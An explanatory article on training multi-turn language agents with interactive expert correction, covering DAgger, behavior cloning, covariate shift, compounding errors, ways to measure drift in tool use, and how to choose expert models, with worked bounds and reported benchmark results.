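# Interactive expert correction for language agents in long multi-step tasks

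## Imitation, compounding errors and the DAgger algorithm

A language agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools and reading the results. One common way to train such an agent is imitation learning, in which developers record an expert (a person or a stronger model) doing the task well and then train the agent to reproduce the expert's actions. Researchers have used this method for decades on self-driving cars, robots and video games. Its well-known weakness is that a small mistake can put the imitator in a situation that the expert's recordings never contained, where it is likely to make another mistake.

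One remedy is interactive expert correction, in which the agent acts for itself during training, the expert supplies better actions for the situations the agent reaches, and the agent trains on those actions. Most methods of this kind derive from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

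### A software-repair run

An agent that repairs software receives a bug description and access to the code. It searches for files, reads them, runs commands, makes edits, and finally submits a patch, sometimes after as many as 80 turns. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real run in which a weaker model spent the first 29 turns looking for the source of a bug without finding it. The researchers then replaced it with a stronger model, without telling the stronger model that another had produced the earlier steps. The stronger model located the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the problem.

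A *turn* is one response from the model, usually reasoning plus a tool call, followed by the environment's reply. The *history* is everything the agent has read and written so far. The weaker model, which is being trained, is the *student*, and the stronger one is the *expert* (many papers write "teacher"). The *verifier* is an automatic check of the final result, which in this run is the project's unit tests.

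The *state* takes a little more care. It is the agent's whole situation at a given turn: its history together with the condition of the environment, which here means the files as the agent has left them. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the part that the agent can observe as

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where x is the task, each a is an action of the agent and each o is what the environment returned. A *policy* is then a rule that gives, for any state, the probability of each possible next action.

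In a racing game, the state is roughly what is on the screen, and how the car got there hardly matters. A language agent's state also includes its own history, which it rereads before every action. Suppose two agents face the same unmodified codebase, but one has just opened the right file while the other has written three paragraphs arguing that the fault lies in the wrong module. Their next actions will probably differ because their histories differ, even though their environments are identical. Lauffer and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore drift away from its training examples through its own text and the tool results it has collected, as well as through the files it changes.

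### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

The simplest form of imitation is *behavior cloning*. Developers collect complete runs by the expert and train the student to give high probability to the expert's action in each state of those runs. For a language agent, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the expert's transcripts.

That training data contains only states the expert reached. Once the student acts alone, its own actions determine which states come next. The gap between these two sets of states is called *covariate shift*, and more data of the same kind does not necessarily close it. Ross and colleagues showed this with a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. They trained a simple steering program on a human driver's laps and counted its falls per lap. Adding more laps to the training data did not reduce the falls, because the human's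 laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The student sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed stuck because it had no example of what to do there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already put a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of turns in the task, and let each turn carry a cost between 0 and 1, so that the cost of a whole run lies between 0 and T. Let ε be the probability that the student's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. This is roughly the error rate a developer would measure on expert runs held back from training. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

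J(student) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

One factor of T comes from the student having up to T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it has left the expert's path by any given turn is at most εT. The other comes from assuming the maximum cost of 1 on every turn after that mistake, of which there are at most T.

For a task of 50 turns and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.01 × 50² = 25, half of the maximum. If mistakes did not affect later turns, the expected number would be 0.5. The 25 is an upper limit, and an actual student may do much better, but on some tasks the cost does grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and receives each prediction as input for the next. His formula, with the same 50 steps and 1% error rate, gives about 9.4 expected mistakes.

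### DAgger, step by step

DAgger changes where the training states come from. It runs in rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial student.
2. For round i, form a mixture policy, β_i·expert + (1 − β_i)·student. At each turn the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the student does.
3. Run the mixture on the task several times and record every state it visits.
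4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, no matter who acted there.
5. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the dataset, and retrain the student on everything in it. Then return to step 2 with a smaller β.

After the last round the developer keeps whichever student does best on a validation test.

In DAgger, the expert labels the states the student reaches, but the environment carries out the student's actions. For example, if the student opens the wrong file at turn 12 of a repair run, the expert labels that turn with the search command it would have issued. Turn 13 still begins with the wrong file open, and the expert labels that state as well, so the dataset gains examples of what to do after a mistake. DAgger keeps the earlier data because the student still needs the ordinary states, and because each retraining changes the student's behavior and therefore which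 states it reaches.

The first round usually has β = 1, which makes it plain behavior cloning. After that, β can fall gradually or drop straight to zero. A gradual decline is meant to avoid wasting labels on states that a very poor early student reaches but later versions will not. In the Mario experiment the difference was small. On stages about 4200 to 4300 long, Mario travelled an average distance of 3030 when β was halved each round and 2980 when the student took over fully after the first round. Ross and colleagues suspected that the student acting alone had collected too many copies of the same stuck position, while an occasional expert action freed Mario to reach new ones. When β was multiplied by 0.9 each round, the student improved clearly more slowly. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the kart track.

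### The linear bound and recoverability

The guarantee for DAgger replaces one of the two factors of T with a quantity u. To define it, take any state that the student reaches, let one wrong action happen there, and let the expert play the rest of the task. u is an upper limit on how much that single action can add to the total cost, compared with expert play from the same state. Then

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

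where ε is now the rate of disagreement on the states that the student itself visits. The proof is short. Picture a run in which the student plays the first t turns and the expert plays the rest. Moving the handover one turn later changes the player for a single action. With average probability ε the student's choice there differs from the expert's, and the difference costs at most u. It takes T such moves to turn a run played wholly by the expert into one played wholly by the student.

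This inequality holds for any student with a low error rate on its own states, however it was trained. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds such a student. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one student satisfies the bound up to an added constant, with ε set by the best single policy for all the states collected. The proof assumes that β shrinks exponentially, that the training loss is bounded and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), and that each round gathers unlimited data. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem is better treated as guidance for language agents than as a guarantee.

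With T = 50, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the bound on extra cost is 0.5 for DAgger, against 25 for behavior cloning. Using the same ε for both somewhat favors DAgger, because its error rate is measured on states the student reaches, where agreeing with the expert is presumably harder than on the expert's own runs. Even so, with u = 1 the student could disagree with the expert in half of the states it visits before DAgger's bound reached 25.

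A large u weakens the argument far more. Opening the wrong file wastes a turn or two, after which the expert can carry on almost as before, so u stays near 1. But no expert can undo the deletion of the only copy of a database, and every remaining turn may then count as a failure. At u = 10 the bound is 5. At u = 50, where one mistake ruins everything that follows, the bound is 25 again and the advantage over behavior cloning is gone. Because u covers the worst action in any state the student visits, a single irreversible command can set it for the whole task, even if most mistakes are harmless.

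### AggreVaTe: the student begins and the expert finishes

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A student learning to drive near a cliff goes straight over the edge. From then on the expert's advice is to keep going straight, which is very easy to imitate, so the student scores well on agreement despite having driven off the cliff.

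Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records the costs of actions. For each run, the trainer picks a random turn t. The student plays up to turn t − 1, the trainer tries an exploratory action at turn t, and the expert plays from turn t + 1 to the end. Each run yields one record of the state, the turn, the action tried, and the *cost-to-go*, which is the total cost from that action onward. The trainer pools these records over all rounds, as in DAgger, and trains the student to prefer actions with a low expected cost-to-go. An action that takes the car over the cliff has a very high cost-to-go, while one that the expert can easily repair adds almost nothing. The extra cost is guaranteed to be at most T times the average excess cost-to-go of the best available student, plus terms that vanish as training goes on. This bound has no separate u because the cost-to-go already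 includes the effect of each mistake.

Collecting each record requires a full run that an expert finishes, in an environment that allows restarts. The method can also teach the student to choose a path that only the expert can follow safely. Ross and Bagnell illustrated this with two roads to the same goal. The short road is narrow, with a cliff on either side, and only the expert can drive it, while the long road is safe for everyone. Since the expert always finishes the practice runs, the short road gets a low cost-to-go, and the student learns to take it and eventually falls. The cost-to-go measures what happens if an expert takes over, but after training the student has to finish alone. Work on language agents, such as that of Li and colleagues, often uses the handover from student to expert without the cost estimates.

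### How much of the gap is real

For more than a decade the contrast between T² and T was the standard argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened it considerably. They analyzed behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the student by the negative log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models already train with this loss. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that after n expert runs the shortfall in reward is at most about

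R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent. If every turn earns up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly. The older argument bounded the error rate per turn and multiplied by T to get the chance that a run contains a mistake. Foster and colleagues bounded the chance of any mistake in the run directly. They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this for every class of students, even when mistakes are cheap to repair.

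Language agents meet only some of the conditions for this result. The student must use the same parameters at every turn, which these models do. The expert must be deterministic, but language models usually sample their actions. For stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues found that the number of runs required can grow as T² again, with or without interaction. The student must also be able to represent the expert's policy, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a far larger one.

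*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when that last condition fails. Even if some available student comes close to the expert, ordinary next-token training can return one whose error, relative to that best student, grows with the length of the sequence, so errors compound again. The paper's lower bound applies to any objective that sums losses over tokens, including those of interactive methods. Collecting expert labels on the student's own states therefore does not in general solve the problem when the student is too weak to match the expert.

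Foster and colleagues counted cost in complete runs, but interaction has a clearer advantage when cost is counted per label. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyzes a version of DAgger that runs the current student, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for an action there, and updates immediately. If each such label costs C times as much as one step of an ordinary expert recording, the method has a better guarantee than behavior cloning for the same money when C is well below R/u. With 50 turns that each count and u = 1, a label could cost several times as much as a recorded step and still be the better choice. The proof again assumes a deterministic expert that the student can represent. In simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, the interactive method matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks with half as many labels,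 and gained less on the easier ones.

The ratio R/u also applies when only the final result counts, as with unit tests on a patch. R is then 1, and u is the largest drop in the chance of success that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterward. The bound for behavior cloning is also smaller in this case. With 50 turns and a 1% error rate, the success rate falls by at most 0.5. If a wrong action followed by expert play never lowers the chance of success by more than 0.1, the interactive bound is 0.05. If one wrong action can lower that chance from 1 to 0, the two bounds are equal.

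Foster and colleagues found that interaction can also help for a reason other than task length. In their two-step example, the expert's first move is too intricate to learn from a reasonable number of examples, but its second is simple. A student trained by behavior cloning has to learn the intricate move, whereas a DAgger student can get it wrong and learn to recover at the second step. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles the position of a small agent that will never search a codebase as cleverly as its expert and could still learn to notice that it has opened the wrong file.

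### Two other ways to learn from the student's own runs

In *reinforcement learning from verifier rewards*, the student attempts a task several times, the verifier passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. This requires no expert, but a single pass or fail for dozens of turns doesn't show which turns went wrong. If every attempt fails, there is no successful attempt to learn from.

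In *on-policy distillation*, the student acts and a stronger model scores each token the student wrote by the probability it would have given that token. This feedback is much denser than a single verdict, but the stronger model never acts, and developers need access to its probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Song and Zheng (2026) trace the method's motivation to DAgger in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, with the same condition that the expert must be able to recover from the student's mistakes.

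That condition is harder to meet with language models than with karts, because the expert has to read the student's history and can be misled by it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this directly by having a stronger model continue a student's partial solutions. When the student was heading for a wrong answer, the stronger model's accuracy fell sharply, even on problems it could solve by itself. Up to half of its failed continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. So u can be large even though everything in the environment can still be repaired.

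## Measuring drift and compounding errors in tool use

Interactive corrections cost more than ordinary expert recordings, and they mainly add coverage of the states the student reaches by itself. They are worth the extra money only if the student does worse in those states than in states the expert reaches. A developer can check this in advance, though the most obvious signs of compounding errors are easy to misread.

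### What per-turn reliability implies

Suppose an agent acts correctly on 99% of turns, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, its chance of success over 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If it repairs half of its errors before they do lasting damage, only 0.5% of turns ruin the task. Its chance of success is then 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, the same as if it made half as many errors and repaired none.

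Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task an agent completes with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% per-step accuracy has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. These figures apply to an agent that never corrects itself and whose accuracy is constant and independent from step to step.

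Tool use breaks the independence assumption in several ways. An agent that edits the wrong function at turn 12 runs all its later tests against a file it has damaged. If it has written that the fault lies in the parser, it rereads that sentence before every later action. It can also fall into a loop, as the student did in the 29-turn search that Lauffer and colleagues reproduce. The bug was in config.py, which the student opened with its fourth action. It then paged through three files in blocks of about 50 lines, started again on two of them, and twice got an error for requesting lines past the end of a file. The expert read the last two blocks of config.py and identified the fault. When Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures of their 32-billion-parameter student, it identified loops as the cause of 58% of the runs that ended without a patch.

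Dependence between errors matters only when some errors can be repaired, because if every error is fatal, what the agent does after the first one makes no difference. If the agent that repairs half of its errors has an error rate that rises from 1% to 5% after the first error, its chance of success over 50 turns falls from 78% to about 71%.

Errors can also cluster without causing one another, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% per turn, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.8%. The average is still 1%, but nine in ten errors happen on hard tasks, so the error rate just after an error is about 1.6%. A developer who looked only at the logs might conclude that earlier errors had caused the later ones. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment that changes the history and holds the task fixed.

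### Two measurements of drift

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far students and expert move apart as a run goes on. Their two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had already learned by behavior cloning from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers picked 10 software-repair tasks at random and collected 50 runs per model. At each turn they passed the whole history through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers such that similar texts get similar lists. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to groups of 10 embeddings and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert groups:

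d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is a group's average embedding and Σ is its covariance, so the distance grows as the two groups' centers or spreads become more different.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random subsets of the expert's runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation in the expert's behavior does not explain the gap. This is good evidence that behavior cloning left a difference in the histories and that the difference grew over the run.

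The distance between the embeddings of a student's history and an expert's is stronger evidence that the histories differ than that the difference did any harm. A student that reads the tests before the source code will produce a different history from an expert that does the reverse, but both may fix the bug. Lauffer and colleagues list differences in approach, alongside mistakes, as a cause of covariate shift. The embedding also covers all the accumulated text, so one harmless early detour can keep the two embeddings apart for the rest of the run. Measurements from late turns need particular caution, because only the longer runs get that far, and those probably include many in which the agent was stuck.

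Li and colleagues compared the models' choices rather than their histories. They let a student with 4 billion parameters attempt 100 software tasks once each, and at every token of those runs they calculated the reverse KL divergence:

D = Σ p_student(token) · log [ p_student(token) / p_expert(token) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero when both models give the same probabilities, and it becomes large when a token has high probability under the student but low probability under the expert. Li and colleagues plotted the average D against the number of training examples. Under behavior cloning, the average fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, then rose again to about 0.126. For students trained on runs that mixed student and expert turns, the average stayed near 0.10 after the first drop.

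Li and colleagues attribute the rebound to covariate shift, which is plausible, but a student that overfitted its training data could also drift from the expert in every state, including familiar ones. Measuring the same divergence on held-out expert runs would distinguish the two, since covariate shift should cause a rebound mainly on the student's own runs. The curve also plots divergence against training examples rather than turns, so it cannot show whether the gap widens between turn 5 and turn 40. The rebound came with little loss of ability. On a fixed set of 100 test tasks, behavior cloning peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, a difference of one task.

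Averaging over tokens can also hide a serious error. A tool call with the wrong file name may differ from the right call in only two or three tokens, surrounded by hundreds of tokens of reasoning on which the models agree. Divergence can also be low because the expert is making the same mistake as the student, since the expert's probabilities depend on the student's history and that history can mislead it. The measurement also requires access to the expert's token probabilities, while the Fréchet method requires only transcripts.

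### What theory says about the size of the problem

The argument by Foster and colleagues that behavior cloning need not suffer quadratic compounding also yields a way to bound the damage from recorded runs alone. Let ρ be the probability that the student's choice differs from the expert's at least once in a run, and R the largest reward a run can earn. Then

J(expert) − J(student) ≤ R · ρ

where J is now the expected total reward. The value of ρ is the same whether the student or the expert is acting, because until their first disagreement both take identical actions and so visit the same states. A developer can therefore estimate ρ on held-out expert runs, without letting the student act at all.

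When only the final result counts, R is 1. With a 1% error rate, independent between turns, ρ over 50 turns is about 40%. If the expert always succeeds, the 60% success rate calculated above is therefore the worst case. Covariate shift affects what the student does after it leaves the expert's path, so it can change the actual gap between student and expert, but it cannot push the gap past 40 points.

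This result applies poorly to language agents. Two different search commands can find the same file, so with exact matching almost every run contains a disagreement and the bound is uninformative. Most experts also sample their actions, so two runs of the same expert would often differ somewhere, and even a perfect copy of the expert would have a large ρ. Even with a deterministic expert, ρ is guaranteed to shrink as expert runs accumulate only if the student can represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where it cannot.

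In their experiments, Foster and colleagues met the last condition by giving the student the same network architecture as the expert. They also rescaled rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task that required closing a string of brackets in the right order, where longer strings needed a more complex expert that was harder to learn. Long software repairs are probably more like the bracket task than like walking, where step 500 is much like step 50.

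So the theory removes one reason to assume that long tasks require interaction, but it does not show that a small student will avoid drifting or recover after drifting. Both depend on the particular student and how it responds to a history that contains its own errors.

### Errors that remain in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of past errors with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. On every turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

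Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the long error-free history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

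Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now reason before they act, so this exception could matter more than the effect itself. One explanation Sinha and colleagues suggest is that these models drop their old reasoning from the history and so approach each turn afresh. The exception may therefore not carry over to tool use, because the software agents that Lauffer and colleagues studied keep their old reasoning in the history.

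Sinha and colleagues also read published failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for cases in which earlier mistakes led the agent to repeat itself or misjudge its progress. They estimated that such cases made up about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough and subjective, and the sample contained only failed runs.

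*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test with an acting agent. In ordinary ALFWorld runs, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 40.1% of the time when the history contained no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks lead to both more failed actions and lower success rates, so the 33-point gap does not measure the effect of the history.

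To isolate that effect, Wang and colleagues stopped runs partway and inserted one to three turns in which an action failed and changed nothing in the environment. In a comparison group, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. In both groups, the agent then continued from an identical environment with the same number of actions left. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter of the way through the run and then halfway.

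| Turns inserted | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

Failed turns did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. With three turns inserted, about two thirds of the loss came from the added length alone. The effect of failure itself is far smaller than the 33-point gap in the raw data. Wang and colleagues chose failures that left the environment unchanged, so these results exclude the further damage that a mistake such as a bad file edit would do.

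Part of the effect may come from models copying earlier calls in their history. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls and program repair. Each model had a choice of four actions, one of which was bound to fail. The models gave the failing action an average probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the history. When a neutral acknowledgment replaced the error message, most of the rise remained, with the text of the call accounting for 83% of it.

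Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as frequent, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the call. Models this small are a poor guide to current agents, and Gumaan found that the copying weakens with size. Still, his results show that a developer can sometimes reduce repetition without any training by changing what the history records.

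The best way to present an error depends on the model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same error text but varied where it appeared and which parts of the history they kept. Removing the failed exchange often caused Llama models to stop working on the task. Keeping the exchange and delivering the error as a new user message avoided this. On the ToolMaze benchmark, that format raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second set of 24 tasks, some of which involved silent data corruption.

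Past errors can also be useful. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error resolved 76% of later errors of the same type, against 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The comparison is observational, and some types of error may be easier to fix. Still, a history that includes a mistake and its repair may affect an agent quite differently from one with an unrepaired mistake, and Wang and colleagues tested only histories with unrepaired mistakes.

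### A check before paying for corrections

Drift curves can show where in a run to look, but the decision to buy corrections should rest on whether the student acts worse in its own states and whether the expert can do better there. A developer can find out in four steps:

1. Run the student and the expert several times on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same format for the history. Keep the tasks that the expert usually solves and the student usually fails. If there are few of these, the expert has little to teach.
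2. Take states from both sets of runs, matched by task and turn, and have the student propose the next action in each. A reviewer who does not know where a state came from marks each proposal as acceptable or harmful. If the student errs about equally often in both, it lacks a skill that ordinary expert runs could teach. A clearly higher rate in its own states points to covariate shift.
3. Restart some of the student's failed runs from the same environment with an altered history, in which short descriptions replace the failed calls and neutral text makes up the length. If success rises substantially, fix the format before training anything. With 100 restarts per version, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 10 points either way. An effect of 3 points, like the one in ALFWorld, would take roughly 4,000.
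4. Pause other failed runs at, say, turns 10, 20 and 30. From each point, let the expert finish one copy and the student another. Where the expert succeeds and the student does not, there is something to correct. If the expert succeeds from turn 10 but fails from turn 20, the damage happened in between, and corrections need to start before it.

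## Choosing an expert

An expert can be good at a task and still be poor at correcting someone else's attempt. An expert who records a demonstration chooses every step, but one who corrects a student has to read the history the student wrote and find a good next action in a situation the student created. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better than Your Teacher*, give the example of a student that has put the wrong object in the microwave. The expert has to notice that object and take it out before heating the mug, which no clean demonstration would include.

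### Stronger models, informed models and people

A stronger model is usually the easiest expert to find. If it acts in the student's place or rewrites the student's turns, the developer needs only its text, as *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) points out. On-policy distillation also requires its token probabilities. Some providers hide a model's full reasoning and return only a summary with each action, so the student can copy what the expert did but not how it reasoned. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tries to solve this problem. A stronger model can judge whether a step makes sense given the history, but it errs when the history is misleading, and it may miss the same things as the student if both come from the same model family.

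A *privileged expert* is a model that receives information hidden from the student, such as the solution, the unit tests or the location of an object. It doesn't have to be stronger than the student, but the training environment must be able to supply the hidden information. A privileged expert can judge whether a step leads toward the known answer, while a model without that information often has to guess. It typically errs by recommending a step that makes sense only to someone who has seen the answer. It may also reject a sound approach because that approach differs from the given solution.

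A human expert needs tools to read the run, pause it and enter an action. People are slow and inconsistent, and can easily miss a detail from 40 turns earlier. But they can judge things that no test measures, such as whether a customer would accept a reply or whether a patch suits the rest of the codebase. They also know things that the agent cannot see. For example, an engineer who remembers last month's outage may go straight to the faulty module, unintentionally acting as a privileged expert.

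### LEAP

Choudhury and Sodhi's method, LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), has GPT-4o correct a smaller model using information hidden from that model. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, this information lists the important objects, their locations and the best actions. In WebShop, it describes the right product. In InterCode Bash, a set of file-handling tasks in a Unix shell, it is the correct command. Developers can take this information from a simulator, the criteria for success or human notes such as "drawer 3 contains book 2".

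The method is a version of DAgger with a language model as the labeler:

1. Train a first student by behavior cloning on demonstrations.
2. Let the current student attempt the training tasks, and record its reasoning and actions.
3. For each failed run, give the expert the record and the hidden information. The expert picks out the turns that need correction and rewrites the reasoning and the action there, under instructions not to reveal what it knows.
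4. Add the corrections to all the earlier data, fine-tune the student and return to step 2.

As in DAgger, the developer keeps the student that does best on validation tasks. The expert writes its corrections after the run ends and never acts in the environment, so its corrected actions are untested.

The table compares the students with GPT-4o acting alone, without the hidden information. The figures are success rates in percent, except for WebShop's, which are scores out of 100.

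| Benchmark and student | GPT-4o alone | After behavior cloning | Best after LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar games, 8B | 65.7 | 65.7 | 91.8 |
| WebShop, 8B | 58.4 | 29.4 | 61.8 |
| InterCode Bash, 8B | 71.3 | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| InterCode Bash, 70B | 71.3 | 60.3 | 71.8 |

On ALFWorld, almost all of the gain came in the first round, which raised the student's score to 91.0%. The score fell to 83.6% in the second round and recovered in the third, so the validation step matters.

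These results depend on the expert's corrections as well as its hidden information. Choudhury and Sodhi also trained a student only on the privileged expert's complete ALFWorld demonstrations, without corrections. This student succeeded in only 42.5% of games, well below ordinary behavior cloning. When it did succeed, it needed 8.4 actions on average, compared with 10.1 for the student after one round of LEAP. An expert that knows where every object is goes almost straight to the right place, so its demonstrations contain few failed searches and give the student little to imitate when it looks in the wrong place.

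The expert's ability mattered less on ALFWorld than on WebShop. On ALFWorld, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that corrected itself using the hidden information also reached 91.8%. On WebShop, self-correction scored only 39.8, compared with 61.8 when GPT-4o was the expert. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that this is because WebShop's hidden information is less rich, so the expert has more to work out.

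### Corrections the student cannot reproduce

One ALFWorld task is to put two kettles in a cabinet. The hidden information places one of them on stove burner 4, but the student started by searching drawers. An expert told to use the hidden information freely wrote that the student should go straight to stove burner 4 because it contains the kettle, though nothing the student had seen supported this. An expert told to use the information without revealing it also sent the student to stove burner 4, but explained that kettles are more likely to be on burners or countertops than in drawers. The student can apply that reason in another kitchen. An expert that ignored the hidden information also gave a reasonable explanation, but sent the student to a cabinet.

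LEAP's guarantee includes a term for this problem. With J again the expected total reward over T turns, at least one student from the training rounds satisfies

J(student)/T ≥ J(expert)/T − H(ε + γ)

Here J(expert) is the reward of the expert with its hidden information. H has the same role as u in the bound for DAgger, and γ is a training error that shrinks over the rounds. The new term ε, the *realizability gap*, is the average distance between the expert's choices, which depend on the hidden information, and those of the best possible student, which depend only on the history.

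Suppose the kettle is equally likely to be in any of ten places. The informed expert assigns probability 1 to the right place, while a student without that information can do no better than assign 0.1 to each. The distance at that turn is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, out of a maximum of 2, and more training data would not reduce it.

Choudhury and Sodhi's remedy is an expert that stays as close as possible to the informed one while remaining within a fixed distance of what the same model would do uninformed. It chooses an action a with probability proportional to

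p_informed(a) · p_uninformed(a)^λ

where a larger λ gives more weight to what the student could have worked out. Suppose the informed expert gives action A probability 0.6 and action B 0.3, while the uninformed one gives them 0.01 and 0.3. With λ = 1 the products are 0.006 and 0.09, so the compromise expert chooses B 15 times as often as A. GPT-4o did not expose the probabilities this requires, so Choudhury and Sodhi approximated the compromise through the wording of the prompt.

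The experiment compared five prompts that allowed the expert increasing use of the hidden information, with one round of training for each. The student succeeded in 73.1% of ALFWorld games when the expert used none of it. Success peaked at 91.0% with the middle prompt and fell to 5.2% when the expert used the information freely. The student in that last case probably learned to state where an object is without having looked. Developers can guard against this by reading a sample of corrections and rejecting any whose stated reason does not follow from the history.

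### Do experts stay reliable in the student's states?

Information hidden from the student helps an expert recover from the student's mistakes. Researchers disagree about how well a stronger model recovers without it.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, studied ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. All three are multi-turn. Their expert had 30 billion parameters and their students 0.6 to 4 billion. At each turn they computed the expert's *perplexity* on the n tokens that the student had written:

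perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_expert(token) )

Higher perplexity means that the expert found the student's words less likely. Perplexity rose from turn to turn, and another 100 training steps barely lowered it. Li, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the expert's guidance is least reliable where the student most needs it.

The Guided-OPD method lets the expert take some of the turns during training, much like the mixture policy in DAgger. The expert's share of turns falls from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training. Average success was 15.0% for the smallest student, compared with 11.3% under ordinary on-policy distillation, and 25.4% for the largest, compared with 21.1%.

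*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses single-turn mathematics and coding problems, with no tools or environment. It measured how undecided the expert was at each position in 2,048 student answers, using the exponential of the entropy of the expert's next-token distribution. An expert that split its probability equally between four tokens would score 4. The value rose over the course of the answer, and most answers soon contained at least one token outside the expert's top choices. In one case the student began repeating meaningless text, and the expert gave many of the repeated tokens positive scores.

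ADWIN therefore trains on only the opening part of each answer. It picks the shortest opening that would change the student's parameters in nearly the same direction as the full answer. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 40.3% on six benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 37.2% when trained on full answers, and used about a quarter of the computation. Training on a fixed opening of 1,024 tokens reached 40.1%, so most of the benefit came from cutting the answers short.

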